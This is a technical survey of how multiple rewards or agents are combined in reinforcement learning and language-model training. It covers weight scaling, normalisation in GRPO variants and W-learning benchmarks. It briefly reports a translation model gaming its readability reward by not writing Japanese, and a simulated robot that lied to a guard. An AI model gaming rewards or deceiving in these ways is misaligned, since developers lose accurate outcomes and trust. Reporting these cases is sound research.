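The problem of the two doors also arises when two models are combined token by token. Both models begin with A 60% of the time, so the combined system begins with A. It must then continue with x or y, each of which is very unlikely under one of the models. Combining whole answers instead favours B.

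In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in a real model, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They gave it the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that suit both. Multiplying the probabilities token by token gave too much weight to "a great guy", because its early words are plausible after either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan". They then scored 200 completions with a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-answer probabilities and 0.090 with the token-by-token probabilities.

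To fix this, they write many partial answers in parallel, keep reweighting them by the combined probability so far, and replace the less promising ones with copies of the others. With enough partial answers, the results approach the true whole-answer combination. They found on several text tasks that a closer approximation can improve performance, though it takes more computation.

Another remedy is to have all the value estimates refer to the same model. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, train one value function per objective. Each predicts the final reward if the *original* model writes the rest of the answer. At each step, the original model proposes several blocks of text, and the system keeps the block with the highest weighted sum. (It recalculates the weights each time to favour whichever objective is doing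 worst.)

For any given weights, this sum is an exact value, apart from estimation errors. The design resembles random-policy evaluation, with a competent writer in place of random moves. It has a milder version of the same weakness, since it undervalues an opening that would lead to a good result only if the system kept steering afterwards. Son and colleagues report that, in tests with up to 10 objectives, the design did better on the worst-served objective than the methods they compared it with.

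Steering token by token can still beat simpler methods. With three equally weighted objectives, Shi and colleagues' system achieved 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the parameters of the tuned models. When the objectives were harmlessness and humour, it did worse than retraining on the weighted reward.

*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) compares several such systems on helpfulness and harmlessness, using eleven pairs of weights. All the systems in the table except Shi and colleagues' method leave the language model unchanged and steer it with small reward models that score each token. One measure is the weighted reward of the finished answers, averaged over the pairs of weights.

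| System | What steers the text | Average weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| GenARM | Two separately trained reward models | 1.78 |
| Shi and colleagues' method | Two separately tuned language models | 2.36 |
| PARM | One reward model with some separate parameters per objective | 2.75 |
| UniARM | One reward model that takes the weights as an input | 3.58 |

Xie and colleagues argue that combining separately trained reward models can cause conflicts, and the two systems that train a single reward model for both objectives do score highest. UniARM is also trained with many different weights, so it doesn't need retraining when a user changes them. Part of its lead comes from extra training on comparisons that already combine both objectives with the chosen weights, and it scored 3.23 without that extra training.

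The comparison can't show how much the separately trained systems lose by adding self-centred scores, because all four systems still choose one token at a time and differ in several other ways. When the reward models steered a language model with 65 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, PARM nearly caught up with UniARM (3.52 against 3.76), while GenARM reached only 1.99.

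## What do fixed weights mean when the agents' scores are on different scales?

Agents can predict the robot's later actions correctly and still score them in unrelated units. One agent may count pieces of dirt while another counts collisions. The fixed weights then have to both convert between these units and reflect how much the owner cares about each objective.

### A weight means nothing without a unit

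If an engineer multiplies all of an agent's rewards by a positive constant c, its Q-values grow by the same factor. The agent still ranks the actions in the same order, so on its own it would behave exactly as before. In the sum, however, the gaps between its scores are now c times as large. Since

wᵢ · (cQᵢ) = (cwᵢ) · Qᵢ

doubling an agent's rewards has the same effect as doubling its weight.

Humphrys, in *W-learning with subspaces (test in House Robot)*, describes an agent that avoids predators. A strong version receives −10 whenever a predator is visible and 0 otherwise, while a weak version receives −0.1 instead of −10. Both suggest the same actions, but the strong one wins control more often. Agents in his system compete for control rather than adding their scores, but reward size matters in the same way for a sum.

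Suppose the strong version scores fleeing at −1 and eating at −5, while a food agent scores them at 0 and 0.5. If both weights are 1, fleeing totals −1 and eating −4.5, so the creature flees. The weak version scores fleeing at −0.01 and eating at −0.05. With the same weights, fleeing totals −0.01 and eating 0.45, so the creature eats. The weak version would need a weight of 100 to have the same effect as the strong one.

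Rewards that look equal can also have very different influence because of when they arrive. Tajmajer's robot gets +1 for each piece of dirt and −1 for every step on which its battery is low. Suppose the battery is low, and a piece of dirt and a charger are each 20 steps away in different directions. With a discount factor of 0.99, wasting one step lowers the dirt agent's Q-value by about 0.008, because the robot reaches the dirt slightly later. It lowers the recharging agent's Q-value by at least 0.82, because it adds another step with a penalty. With equal weights on the raw Q-values, recharging would have about a hundred times as much influence as the dirt. An owner may well want that, but the list of rewards doesn't make it obvious.

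### What min-max rescaling destroys

Tajmajer argues that raw Q-values can be any real numbers, so simply adding them is not yet meaningful. He therefore rescales each agent's scores in the current state:

scaled Qᵢ(s, a) = [Qᵢ(s, a) − minᵦ Qᵢ(s, b)] / [maxᵦ Qᵢ(s, b) − minᵦ Qᵢ(s, b)]

Multiplying all the agent's rewards by a constant now changes nothing, because the constant cancels. But the formula also removes the difference between a state where the agent has a lot at stake and one where it has almost nothing.

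In the following invented example, the robot is either near a wall or on open floor. The cleaning agent's scores are the same in both places.

| | Turn left | Go straight | Turn right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision agent near the wall | −0.05 | −1 | −0.05 | |
| Collision agent on open floor | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.010 | |
| Cleaning agent in both places | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | |
| Raw sum near the wall | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.15 | Left |
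| Raw sum on open floor | 0.290 | 0.489 | 0.190 | Straight |
| Rescaled sum in both places | 1.33 | 1 | 1 | Left |

The collision agent's scores become 1, 0 and 1 in both places. On open floor, the robot therefore gives up 0.2 of cleaning value to avoid a collision risk worth 0.001. A neural network's estimates could easily be wrong by that much, so the robot may be avoiding a risk that doesn't exist.

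No fixed ratio of weights works in both places once the scores are rescaled. If the rescaled collision scores have weight w and the cleaning scores have weight 1 − w, the robot goes straight in both places when w is below 0.4 and turns left in both when w is above 0.4. With the raw scores and a weight of 1 on cleaning, any collision weight between about 0.21 and 200 works, making the robot turn at the wall and go straight on open floor.

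### Should agents be equally strong?

Humphrys rejects this kind of scaling. He considers dividing an agent's scores by their standard deviation, which also cancels any constant factor, but objects that the designer would then have no easy way to make an agent stronger or weaker. He adds that scaling would fix the agents' inequalities in place rather than make them equal. He wants unequal agents, and sees no extra work in putting their Q-values on one scale, since the designer has to adjust their rewards relative to each other anyway.

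His house robot shows why unequal agents can be useful. He trained each agent once with a reward of 1, then multiplied its Q-values by different factors to test different strengths without retraining. A genetic algorithm searched for good combinations, using a population of 60 over 30 generations. In the best combination, the agent for returning to the charging plug had such a small reward that it never took control. It wasn't needed because another agent, which sought open spaces, took the robot past the plug often enough.

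Humphrys's objection applies only partly to Tajmajer's design, which rescales the scores before multiplying them by weights. The owner can still make collision avoidance stronger, but only by the same factor in every state. To address this, Tajmajer adds a second weight that the system learns for each state.

### Giving each agent a proportional say

Sometimes nobody knows how to convert one agent's units into another's. Ecoffet and Lehman study this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), using agents that represent ethical theories. Each theory's weight is its credence, the probability the designer assigns to the theory being correct.

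In their simplest task, a runaway trolley is about to hit X people, and the robot can divert it onto a track with one person. A utilitarian theory assigns −1 for each person harmed. A deontological theory, which here counts only harm the robot causes by acting, assigns −1 to diverting the trolley and 0 to doing nothing. The deontological theory would express the same preference if it assigned −10 instead of −1. But if each theory has a credence of one half, a robot that follows the weighted sum diverts the trolley when X is above 2 with the −1 score, and only when X is above 11 with the −10 score.

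Ecoffet and Lehman propose a principle of "proportional say", under which a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the units of its scores. They compare two voting methods based on this principle.

In Nash voting, an agent representing each theory learns to spend a limited budget on votes for or against actions, to its own advantage. This works badly in the simple trolley task because neither agent has any reason to save its budget, so the theory with the higher credence always wins, however many people are in danger. Nash voting also failed to find compromises in a task where the robot could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people or do nothing. Diverting the trolley was the middle option for both theories, but the robot never chose it, except through minor training errors.

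Variance voting doesn't let the theories vote tactically. Theory i's vote for an action is

Vᵢ(s, a) = [Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)] / σᵢ

where μᵢ(s) is the theory's average score over the actions in state s. The divisor σᵢ measures how much its scores typically vary between actions, averaged over all the states the robot visits. The arbitrator multiplies the votes by the credences and adds them. In the task with the large man, this produced the compromise whenever the two credences were fairly similar.

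σᵢ is the same in every state, whereas min-max rescaling uses a new divisor in each one. Dividing by σᵢ therefore still gives an agent more influence in states where its scores differ more between actions. Suppose the cleaning robot spends one step in 20 near the wall and the rest on open floor. The divisors are then about 0.10 for the collision agent and 0.125 for the cleaning agent. Near the wall, the collision agent favours left over straight by 9.5 after division, and the cleaning agent favours straight by 1.6. On open floor, the collision agent's margin is only 0.01, so the robot goes straight.

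Once training has settled, variance voting is a fixed-weight sum with weights equal to credence divided by σᵢ, so it offers a way to choose fixed weights when the units are unknown. It doesn't correct scores that assume their own agent will choose every later action, though. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the theories with ordinary Q-learning, the robot often lied to a guard to get access to the large man and then didn't push him. Sarsa-style updates solved this.

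### Does Arrow's theorem rule out a good arbitrator?

Economists have long known that combining preferences is difficult when voters only rank the options. Suppose three agents rank three actions as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Left | Straight | Right |
| Agent 2 | Straight | Right | Left |
| Agent 3 | Right | Left | Straight |

If only left and right are available, right wins by two votes to one. If straight is then added and the arbitrator chooses left, the extra option has changed the choice from right to left, even though no agent has changed how it ranks those two actions. A similar reversal occurs if the arbitrator chooses straight or right, because each action loses to another by two votes to one.

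This example concerns majority voting, but Arrow's impossibility theorem covers every rule that uses only rankings. Ecoffet and Lehman list three properties that an arbitrator should have:

- No single agent, fixed in advance, decides everything.
- If every agent prefers action A to action B, the arbitrator doesn't choose B.
- If the arbitrator chooses A when B is available, adding another action doesn't make it choose B.

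By the theorem, no deterministic rule has all three properties if there are at least three actions and the agents can rank them in any way. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued in 2006 that this rules out an ideal arbitrator for agents whose rewards are not comparable.

Choosing an agent at random and taking its preferred action avoids the theorem, but a robot that does this never takes a compromise action. Random selection can also be dangerous. If an agent with a 0.1% chance of selection would choose a disastrous action, and the arbitrator draws again at each of 2,000 steps, this agent has an 86% chance of getting control at least once.

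Giving the arbitrator scores instead of rankings doesn't help by itself. If changing one agent's units must not change the arbitrator's choice, it can't compare the size of one agent's gain with another's loss, and the impossibility remains. Min-max rescaling meets this requirement but lacks the third property. In the trolley task, suppose X is 10 and the credences are 0.6 for the utilitarian theory and 0.4 for the deontological one. After rescaling, diverting the trolley wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now add a "doomsday" action that scores −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. Neither theory would recommend it, but it stretches the utilitarian scale so much that the difference between one victim and ten almost disappears. Doing nothing now wins by 0.98 to 0.96. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same weakness in variance voting, where adding doomsday often changed the robot's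 choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

A raw weighted sum has all three properties, because adding an action doesn't affect the totals of the others. The theorem doesn't rule it out because the sum treats the agents' units as comparable, so the result is only as good as that comparison. The owner of a cleaning robot can make the comparison by deciding how many pieces of dirt an avoided collision is worth. If it is worth five, the reward for a collision should be −5 when the reward for each piece of dirt is +1.

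No one owns the moral theories, so no one can settle how their scales compare. Ecoffet and Lehman credit the philosopher Toby Ord with the idea of seeking a universal scale, perhaps by asking people to compare a lie under one theory with a death under another. A scale could also be inferred from people's decisions. When engineers write all of a robot's reward functions, they can choose the units themselves, so Arrow's theorem is mainly a reason to choose them carefully rather than an argument against adding Q-values.

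### Measuring which agent really decides

Neither the weights nor the size of the Q-values shows how much each agent affects the robot's choices, so engineers need to measure it. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* introduces a measure called "influence", which is how much the decision would change without one component of the reward.

The measure is designed for continuous actions, such as the power of an engine. A learner of this type improves an action by moving it in the direction in which the total Q-value rises fastest. The influence of component i is the difference that removing it makes to this step:

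Iᵢ = λ ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖

Here ∇ is the slope with respect to the action, Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, and λ is the step size. Because the total is a weighted sum, component i's influence equals λwᵢ‖∇Qᵢ‖ when its weight is positive. A component can therefore have a very large value but almost no influence if that value barely changes with the action. Dividing each influence by the sum of all the influences gives that component's share.

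For three separate actions, a simple version compares the gap between each agent's best and worst scores. In the wall example, the collision agent accounts for 76% of the sum of these gaps near the wall and 0.3% on open floor. After min-max rescaling, its share is 50% in both places.

The researchers used the measure to find out why a simulated two-legged robot had learned to stand still on an obstacle course. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, which discouraged the robot from trying to walk. They started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, which led to faster progress over 10 trials. In a simulated moon landing, rewards the designers had added as guidance, such as those for position and speed, kept a large influence throughout training, much as Juozapaitis and colleagues had found.

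Influence measures how much each agent drives the decisions, but how much it should drive them depends on the situation. A 0.3% share for a collision agent is fine on open floor but alarming next to a staircase.

### Training language models on several rewards

Developers who train language models with several rewards also have to decide whether to rescale them. Many use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The program scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that answer. The problem of self-centred Q-values doesn't arise here, because there is only one learner and the rewards are for whole answers.

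Developers usually add the rewards and then normalise the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues show in *MO-GRPO* (2025) that this favours whichever reward varies most. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

They tested both orders on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. After normal GRPO training, the readability score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by not writing in Japanese. A separate language model used as a judge rated its translations better than the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers normalised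 the rewards separately, this rose to 68.8%.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) independently makes a similar proposal and adds a normalisation across the whole batch of prompts. It argues that GRPO loses information by normalising the total reward. Suppose the model writes two answers and there are two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, although the better answer now satisfies both goals. Normalising each reward separately makes the advantages twice as large in the second case as in the first.

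In a test of calling software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format, this method raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 30.2% to 32.8% over five runs. The share of correctly formatted answers rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted answers. On competition mathematics, the gains were large for some models and tests, but GRPO was slightly ahead on others.

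#### When normalising cancels the weight

Changing the weights can have little effect. Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers and for keeping them under 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a difficult mathematics test by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method. The researchers attribute this to length being so much easier to control that the model meets the limit first regardless of the weight. Changing the weight had a more predictable effect when they gave the length reward only to correct answers. With separate normalisation, this restriction raised accuracy on that test from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

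Normalising can even cancel a weight completely. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, use a main reward of 1 or −1 and add a small bonus λb for the style of reasoning, where λ is 0.1 and the bonus is never more than 0.05 in either direction. If all the answers in a group get the same main reward, only the bonus varies, and the advantage is

λ(b − b̄) / (λs + ε) ≈ (b − b̄) / s

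where b̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of b in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weight λ drops out, and the small bonus produces advantages of normal size. This is the language-model version of the robot on open floor, where a difference of 0.001 counts as much as a crash.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded language-model agents for predicting what they would observe next. The researchers varied the weight on this reward over a tenfold range, but normalisation cancelled the weight, and training collapsed at every setting.

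Normalising each score separately cancels any weight that developers applied beforehand. *RVPO* (2026) gives the example of pass-or-fail criteria weighted 1.0 if essential and 0.3 if optional. Multiplying a criterion's score by 0.3 before normalising it does not change the normalised score, so developers have to apply the weights afterwards. In single training runs on medical questions, though, doing so did not consistently improve results.

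#### Normalising changes the exchange rate

Separate normalisation also changes the relative value that the developer gave each reward. Suppose there are four answers and two equally weighted rewards. Answer A earns only the first reward, B and C earn only the second, and D earns neither. A, B and C have the same total, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. After separate normalisation, and before any adjustment across the batch, A gets 0.63 while B and C get 0.37, because the first reward is rarer in this group. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that equal totals generally stop giving equal advantages, and describes this as useful extra information. It is useful if the original units were arbitrary, but it distorts the developer's intent if the two rewards were meant to be worth the same.

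Normalising each reward separately also doesn't give every reward equal influence over a whole training run. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) points out that a reward contributes nothing when all the answers in a group score the same on it, so rewards that rarely vary have less effect overall. It proposes correcting the weights for this. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) deals with overlap between rewards. Rewards that tend to rise together reinforce each other in the sum, so two near-copies of one reward count almost twice. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) adjusts the weights according to how far the model has already mastered each reward.

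Overlap between rewards may explain a negative result in Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026). He trained a search agent with five rewards, including answer accuracy, use of evidence and cost. None of the four versions that normalised the rewards separately beat a single combined reward in which the other rewards depended on accuracy. He blames the correlations between the rewards, since searching well tends to improve the use of evidence and raise the cost. But one version was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the four failures are not equally informative.

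In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) keep the original weighted sum and change only its divisor. The new divisor depends on how strongly the rewards correlate, not on their size. The answers within a group therefore keep the order and relative gaps that the developer's weights imply, and only the overall size of the update changes. The researchers used seven overlapping rewards to train models to write code, and measured the share of problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over four tests.

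| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

Normalising each reward separately made almost no difference for the three smaller models. The developers had already put all seven rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and chosen weights between 0.05 and 0.60, so there was no large difference in scale to correct, unlike in the bandit-style example, where the standard deviations were 1 and 5.

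## Do weights that change with the situation solve the problem?

Once every agent's scores run from 0 to 1, an agent with a lot at stake looks the same as one with almost nothing at stake. A fixed weight can't restore the difference, but one that changes with the state might. Tajmajer has each agent learn such a weight and still adds up the scores. Humphrys has each agent learn how much it loses when another agent's action is taken, and the agent with the most to lose chooses the action.

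### How an agent learns its decision value

Tajmajer starts from the idea that a decision matters more when a reward or penalty is close. A robot about to hit a wall should listen to its collision agent, and a robot next to a piece of dirt should listen to its dirt agent. Rewards and penalties both count, so each agent gets a second reward signal that ignores the sign:

ρᵢ = |rᵢ|

A collision and a piece of dirt both give a signal of 1. The agent then estimates the discounted total of this signal from the current state:

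Dᵢ(s) = E[ρᵢ,₁ + γρᵢ,₂ + γ²ρᵢ,₃ + …]

where ρᵢ,₁ is the signal from the next action. Later signals count for less, so the total rises as the robot approaches something that brings a reward or a penalty.

D can be any positive number, and its range differs between agents, so Tajmajer converts it into a weight between 0 and 1:

dᵢ = σ((Dᵢ − αᵢ) / βᵢ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here αᵢ is roughly the average of Dᵢ over the states the robot visits, and βᵢ is roughly its standard deviation. The resulting decision value, dᵢ, is 0.5 when Dᵢ is at its average, 0.88 when it is two standard deviations above and 0.12 when it is two below.

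The arbitrator multiplies each agent's rescaled scores by the decision value and by a priority pᵢ that the user sets:

total(s, a) = Σ dᵢ · pᵢ · scaled Qᵢ(s, a)

It also adds a tiny random number to each total, so that it picks at random if all the decision values are 0.

### A smaller effect than the idea suggests

In the earlier example of the robot near a wall and on open floor, no fixed ratio of weights worked in both places after rescaling. Suppose again that the robot spends one step in 20 near the wall, and that the collision agent's D has one value there and a lower one everywhere else. D is then 4.4 standard deviations above its average near the wall and 0.23 below it on open floor. The collision agent's decision values are 0.99 near the wall and 0.44 on open floor. Suppose the cleaning agent's decision value is 0.5 in both places.

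| Place and priorities | Turn left | Go straight | Turn right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the wall, equal priorities | 1.15 | 0.50 | 0.99 | Left |
| Open floor, equal priorities | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.44 | Left |
| Near the wall, cleaning priority doubled | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.99 | Left |
| Open floor, cleaning priority doubled | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.44 | Straight |

With equal priorities, the robot still turns away from a negligible risk on open floor. The gap between the collision agent's best and worst raw scores is 950 times as large near the wall as on open floor, but the agent's weight is only slightly more than twice as large. Danger is rare, so the ordinary state lies close to the average, and the sigmoid gives the collision agent a weight close to 0.5 there.

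Doubling the priority of cleaning makes the robot behave correctly in both places. Any cleaning priority between about 1.33 and 2.96 times the collision priority works. With fixed weights, doubling the cleaning weight would send the robot into the wall. Decision values can therefore solve a problem that fixed weights on rescaled scores can't, if the priorities are suitable.

The definition of D raises another difficulty. Tajmajer says that D refers to the policy the agent would follow by itself. A perfect collision agent would never hit anything, so its D would be 0 even right in front of a wall. His update rule calculates something else:

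Dᵢ(s) ← Dᵢ(s) + α [ρᵢ + γDᵢ(s′) − Dᵢ(s)]

It uses the states the robot actually visits, so it learns how often the robot collides when all the agents vote and some moves are random. The collision agent's weight rises near walls because the robot sometimes hits them.

D also measures how much reward or penalty is coming, which can differ from how much depends on the next action. A heavy robot that is sliding into a wall and can't stop has a high D for collisions, even though no action can prevent the crash. The collision agent's scores are almost equal, but rescaling stretches their tiny differences to the full range from 0 to 1. The decision value then gives them a large weight.

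The weight on the recharging agent should depend most on the battery level, but the networks apparently don't receive that information. Each network's only input is a picture of the area in front of the robot, which shows walls, obstacles, dirt and charging areas. If the battery level is indeed missing, the weight can rise when a charger comes into view but not when the battery runs low.

### The vacuum cleaner experiment

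Tajmajer tested decision values in the simulated cleaning robot described at the beginning, which has three actions and three rewards. He compared a version that used decision values with one that set them all to 1, which is a fixed-weight sum of rescaled scores. He trained each version six times, for a million steps each time, with equal priorities. The share of random moves fell from 100% to 10% over the first 100,000 steps and stayed there.

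He then tested every trained system with ten sets of priorities, for 100 episodes each, on the same sequence of random maps. The table gives the sum of all three rewards per episode, averaged over the six systems. All the totals are negative because the penalties for collisions and low battery outweigh the reward for dirt.

| Priorities (collision, dirt, recharging) | Decision values | Fixed weights | Higher total |
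|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −75.9 | −38.5 | Fixed |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −42.1 | −23.7 | Fixed |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | −69.6 | −27.7 | Fixed |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | −125.6 | −224.2 | Decision values |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | −74.4 | −207.3 | Decision values |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | −130.1 | −74.2 | Fixed |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | −114.5 | −69.3 | Fixed |
| 1, 0, 0 | −74.1 | −90.6 | Decision values |
| 0, 1, 0 | −293.3 | −543.4 | Decision values |
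| 0, 0, 1 | −327.2 | −123.3 | Fixed |

Tajmajer's main claim is that decision values preserved or improved the robot's overall performance in seven of the nine settings with unequal priorities. Getting seven requires comparing each system with its own total at equal priorities and counting the settings where the percentage change was better with decision values. Tajmajer's 2018 conference version words the claim as a comparison with the equal-priority baseline alone. By that standard the count is four, because the total with decision values fell in the other five settings.

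The percentages are also misleading because the system with fixed weights started from a much better total. With priorities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, it lost 35.7 points, or 93% of 38.5. The system with decision values lost more, 54.2 points, but that is only 71% of 75.9, so this setting counts as one of its seven successes.

In absolute totals, fixed weights did better at equal priorities and in five of the seven settings in which more than one agent votes. Weighting the three rewards by the user's priorities, instead of treating a collision and a piece of dirt as equally important, doesn't change which system wins in any of the seven settings.

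However, the only two settings where decision values did better are the ones where dirt had the highest priority, and the difference there was large. The average totals over the seven settings are therefore close, at −90.3 with decision values and −95.0 with fixed weights. With priorities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, decision values reduced the collision penalty from 218.9 to 90.0, and the robot collected almost exactly the same amount of dirt. This is what we would expect if, as Tajmajer proposed, a collision agent with a low priority gets more influence near a wall.

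The settings that favour recharging make this explanation less convincing. The collision agent again had a priority of 0.2 or 0.3, but with decision values the collision penalty rose, from 86.7 to 140.6 and from 80.8 to 123.1.

#### The settings with only one active agent

In the last three rows of the table, two of the three priorities are 0. Multiplying the remaining agent's scores by a positive number can't change which action it ranks first, so decision values have no effect on the robot's choices during these tests. The differences must come from training, when the two versions gathered different experience. The version with decision values also had to learn them with the same networks that estimate the Q-values.

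The totals differ by 250 points when only dirt counts and by 204 points when only recharging counts, while the largest difference in the other seven settings is 133 points. Tajmajer reports averages without the spread between training runs, so differences in training could account for much of the table, including the two clear successes of decision values. A better test would use the same trained agents with decision values switched on and off. Tajmajer has published the code, so other researchers could run this test.

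He suggests that noise may explain the lower total at equal priorities. When the robot sees no objects, the totals for the three actions may be very similar, and small changes in the decision values can switch control from one agent to another at every step. He proposes giving the networks several pictures in a row to steady them. Rescaling probably contributes too, because it stretches the scores of an agent with nothing in view to the full range from 0 to 1.

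### W-learning: the agent with the most to lose decides

Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, had proposed a more direct measure of what an agent has at stake. Each agent suggests only its favourite action, together with a number W for the current state. The arbitrator carries out the suggestion with the highest W. Every agent that it did not obey then compares what it expected from its own action with what it got:

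Wᵢ(s) moves towards Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − [rᵢ + γ · maxᵦ Qᵢ(s′, b)]

The first term is agent i's score for aᵢ, the action it prefers. The bracket contains the reward the agent received when the robot took a different action, plus the discounted value of the next state. The difference is the agent's loss from the robot not taking aᵢ.

In the example of the wall and the open floor, the collision agent loses 0.95 near the wall if the robot follows the cleaning agent and goes straight. The cleaning agent loses only 0.2 if the robot turns left instead, so the collision agent wins. On open floor, the collision agent would lose only 0.001, so the cleaning agent wins. W-learning makes the right choice in both places without adjusting the weights, but so did a plain sum of the agents' unrescaled scores.

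In *W-learning (Minimize the Worst Unhappiness)*, Humphrys explains why the agent in control doesn't update its W. An obeyed agent loses nothing, so if it did update, its W would sink towards 0 until another agent overtook it. That agent's W would then sink too, and the competition would never end. But without these updates, a winning W that started too high, or became too high after one unlucky experience, would never be corrected. He avoids this by starting the W values low, or by choosing winners partly at random at first.

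The agents don't need to understand each other's actions, since each observes only the reward and the next state. This is an advantage over adding Q-values, which requires every agent to score every action.

The drawback is that the robot always carries out some agent's first choice. In Tajmajer's example it would turn left or right, because neither agent ranks going straight first. It would also miss good compromises, such as route C in the three-route cleaning example. If the agents share the same actions, *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)* recommends Humphrys's rule of minimising the largest loss instead, partly because it can choose such compromises.

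### Eight agents in a house

*The House Robot problem* describes the simulated world in which Humphrys tested these methods. A robot moves around a 15-by-15 grid with walls, dirt, fires, family members and strangers. It gets 1 point for picking up dirt, 5 for putting out a fire and 0.1 for reaching its charging plug. It loses 1 point for getting in the way of family, and smaller amounts for every step on which there is a fire or an unseen stranger.

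The table shows average points per 100 steps. He measured the single learner over 20,000 steps in 30 randomly arranged houses.

| Method | How it chooses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single learner | One Q-learner trained on the overall reward | 6.285 |
| Hand-coded program | Fire first, then people, then dirt | 8.612 |
| W-learning, partial view | Highest learned loss; each agent sees only what concerns it | 13.446 |
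| Hierarchical Q-learning | A switch learns from the overall reward which agent to obey | 13.641 |
| W-learning, full view | Highest learned loss; each agent's W depends on the full state | 14.871 |
| Highest Q-value | The agent with the highest score for its favourite action wins | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | Highest loss, calculated directly from the Q-values | 18.212 |

W-learning with a partial view did about as well as the hierarchical system while storing 1,600 numbers instead of 9.6 million, but the partial view makes its estimates crude. Humphrys gives the example of a smoke agent that sees only the direction of smoke. The dirt agent sometimes opposes it and sometimes doesn't, for reasons the smoke agent can't see, and a single W averages all these cases.

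Negotiated W-learning avoids the averaging. The program starts with a random agent in charge, and each of the others uses its own score for that agent's action to calculate how much it would lose. The agent with the largest loss takes over if its loss is larger than the loss that put the current leader in charge, and the comparison starts again. With eight agents, it took an average of 2.3 rounds to settle on an action.

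The rule that follows the highest Q-value came second, although it ignores what the other agents would lose. In *W=Q (Maximize the Best Happiness)*, Humphrys gives an example where it should fail. Suppose agent 1 scores two actions at 1.1 and 1, while agent 2 scores them at 0 and 0.9. The rule picks the first action because 1.1 is the highest score. W-learning picks the second because agent 2 would lose 0.9 under the first action, while agent 1 would lose only 0.1 under the second. He thinks such conflicts were rare in the house. Two actions that are almost equally good for one agent are usually moves in similar directions, so the choice between them makes little difference to the other agent either.

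The single learner's low score doesn't show that a single learner must do worse. With 1.2 million states and nine actions, it couldn't keep a table of Q-values or try every combination, so Humphrys used small neural networks. The W-learning methods and the highest-Q rule also had an advantage over it, because Humphrys used a genetic algorithm to tune their agents' reward sizes to earn the most overall reward. These sizes act as fixed weights. W-learning adjusts the agents' influence from state to state, but someone still has to choose the reward sizes.

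### A real robot did best with a single learner

Humphrys's comparison left out the sum of Q-values, but Surmeli and Gross (2002) tested it alongside W-learning in *Behavior Coordination for a Mobile Visuo-Motor System in an Augmented Real-World Environment*. Their robot, a miniature wheeled Khepera with eight infrared sensors and a 360-degree camera, drove through a maze with wooden obstacles and projected patches of colour. One agent learned to drive fast and straight without bumping into things, another to reach blue patches and a third to avoid red ones. A single learner trained on the sum of the three rewards.

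The robot drove from each of seven starting positions until it hit something or had taken 51 steps. The score is the average reward per step, summed over the seven positions.

| Method | Score (standard deviation) | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single learner | 6.6 (4.3) | 238.7 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 2.3 (3.4) | 193.0 |
| Sum of Q-values | 1.9 (3.1) | 254.8 |
| W-learning | 1.3 (2.5) | 211.4 |
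| W-learning, full view | −0.7 (1.9) | 134.0 |
| Obstacle agent alone | −3.9 (4.8) | 292.3 |
| Random moves | −23.9 (9.1) | 100.0 |

The single learner beat every form of coordination. The sum of Q-values came between the two best versions of W-learning, but the differences among these three are small compared with the standard deviations. A collision ended the run, so the step counts indicate how well the robot avoided obstacles. The robot ran for more steps with the sum than with any form of W-learning or the single learner, so adding Q-values didn't make it unusually likely to collide.

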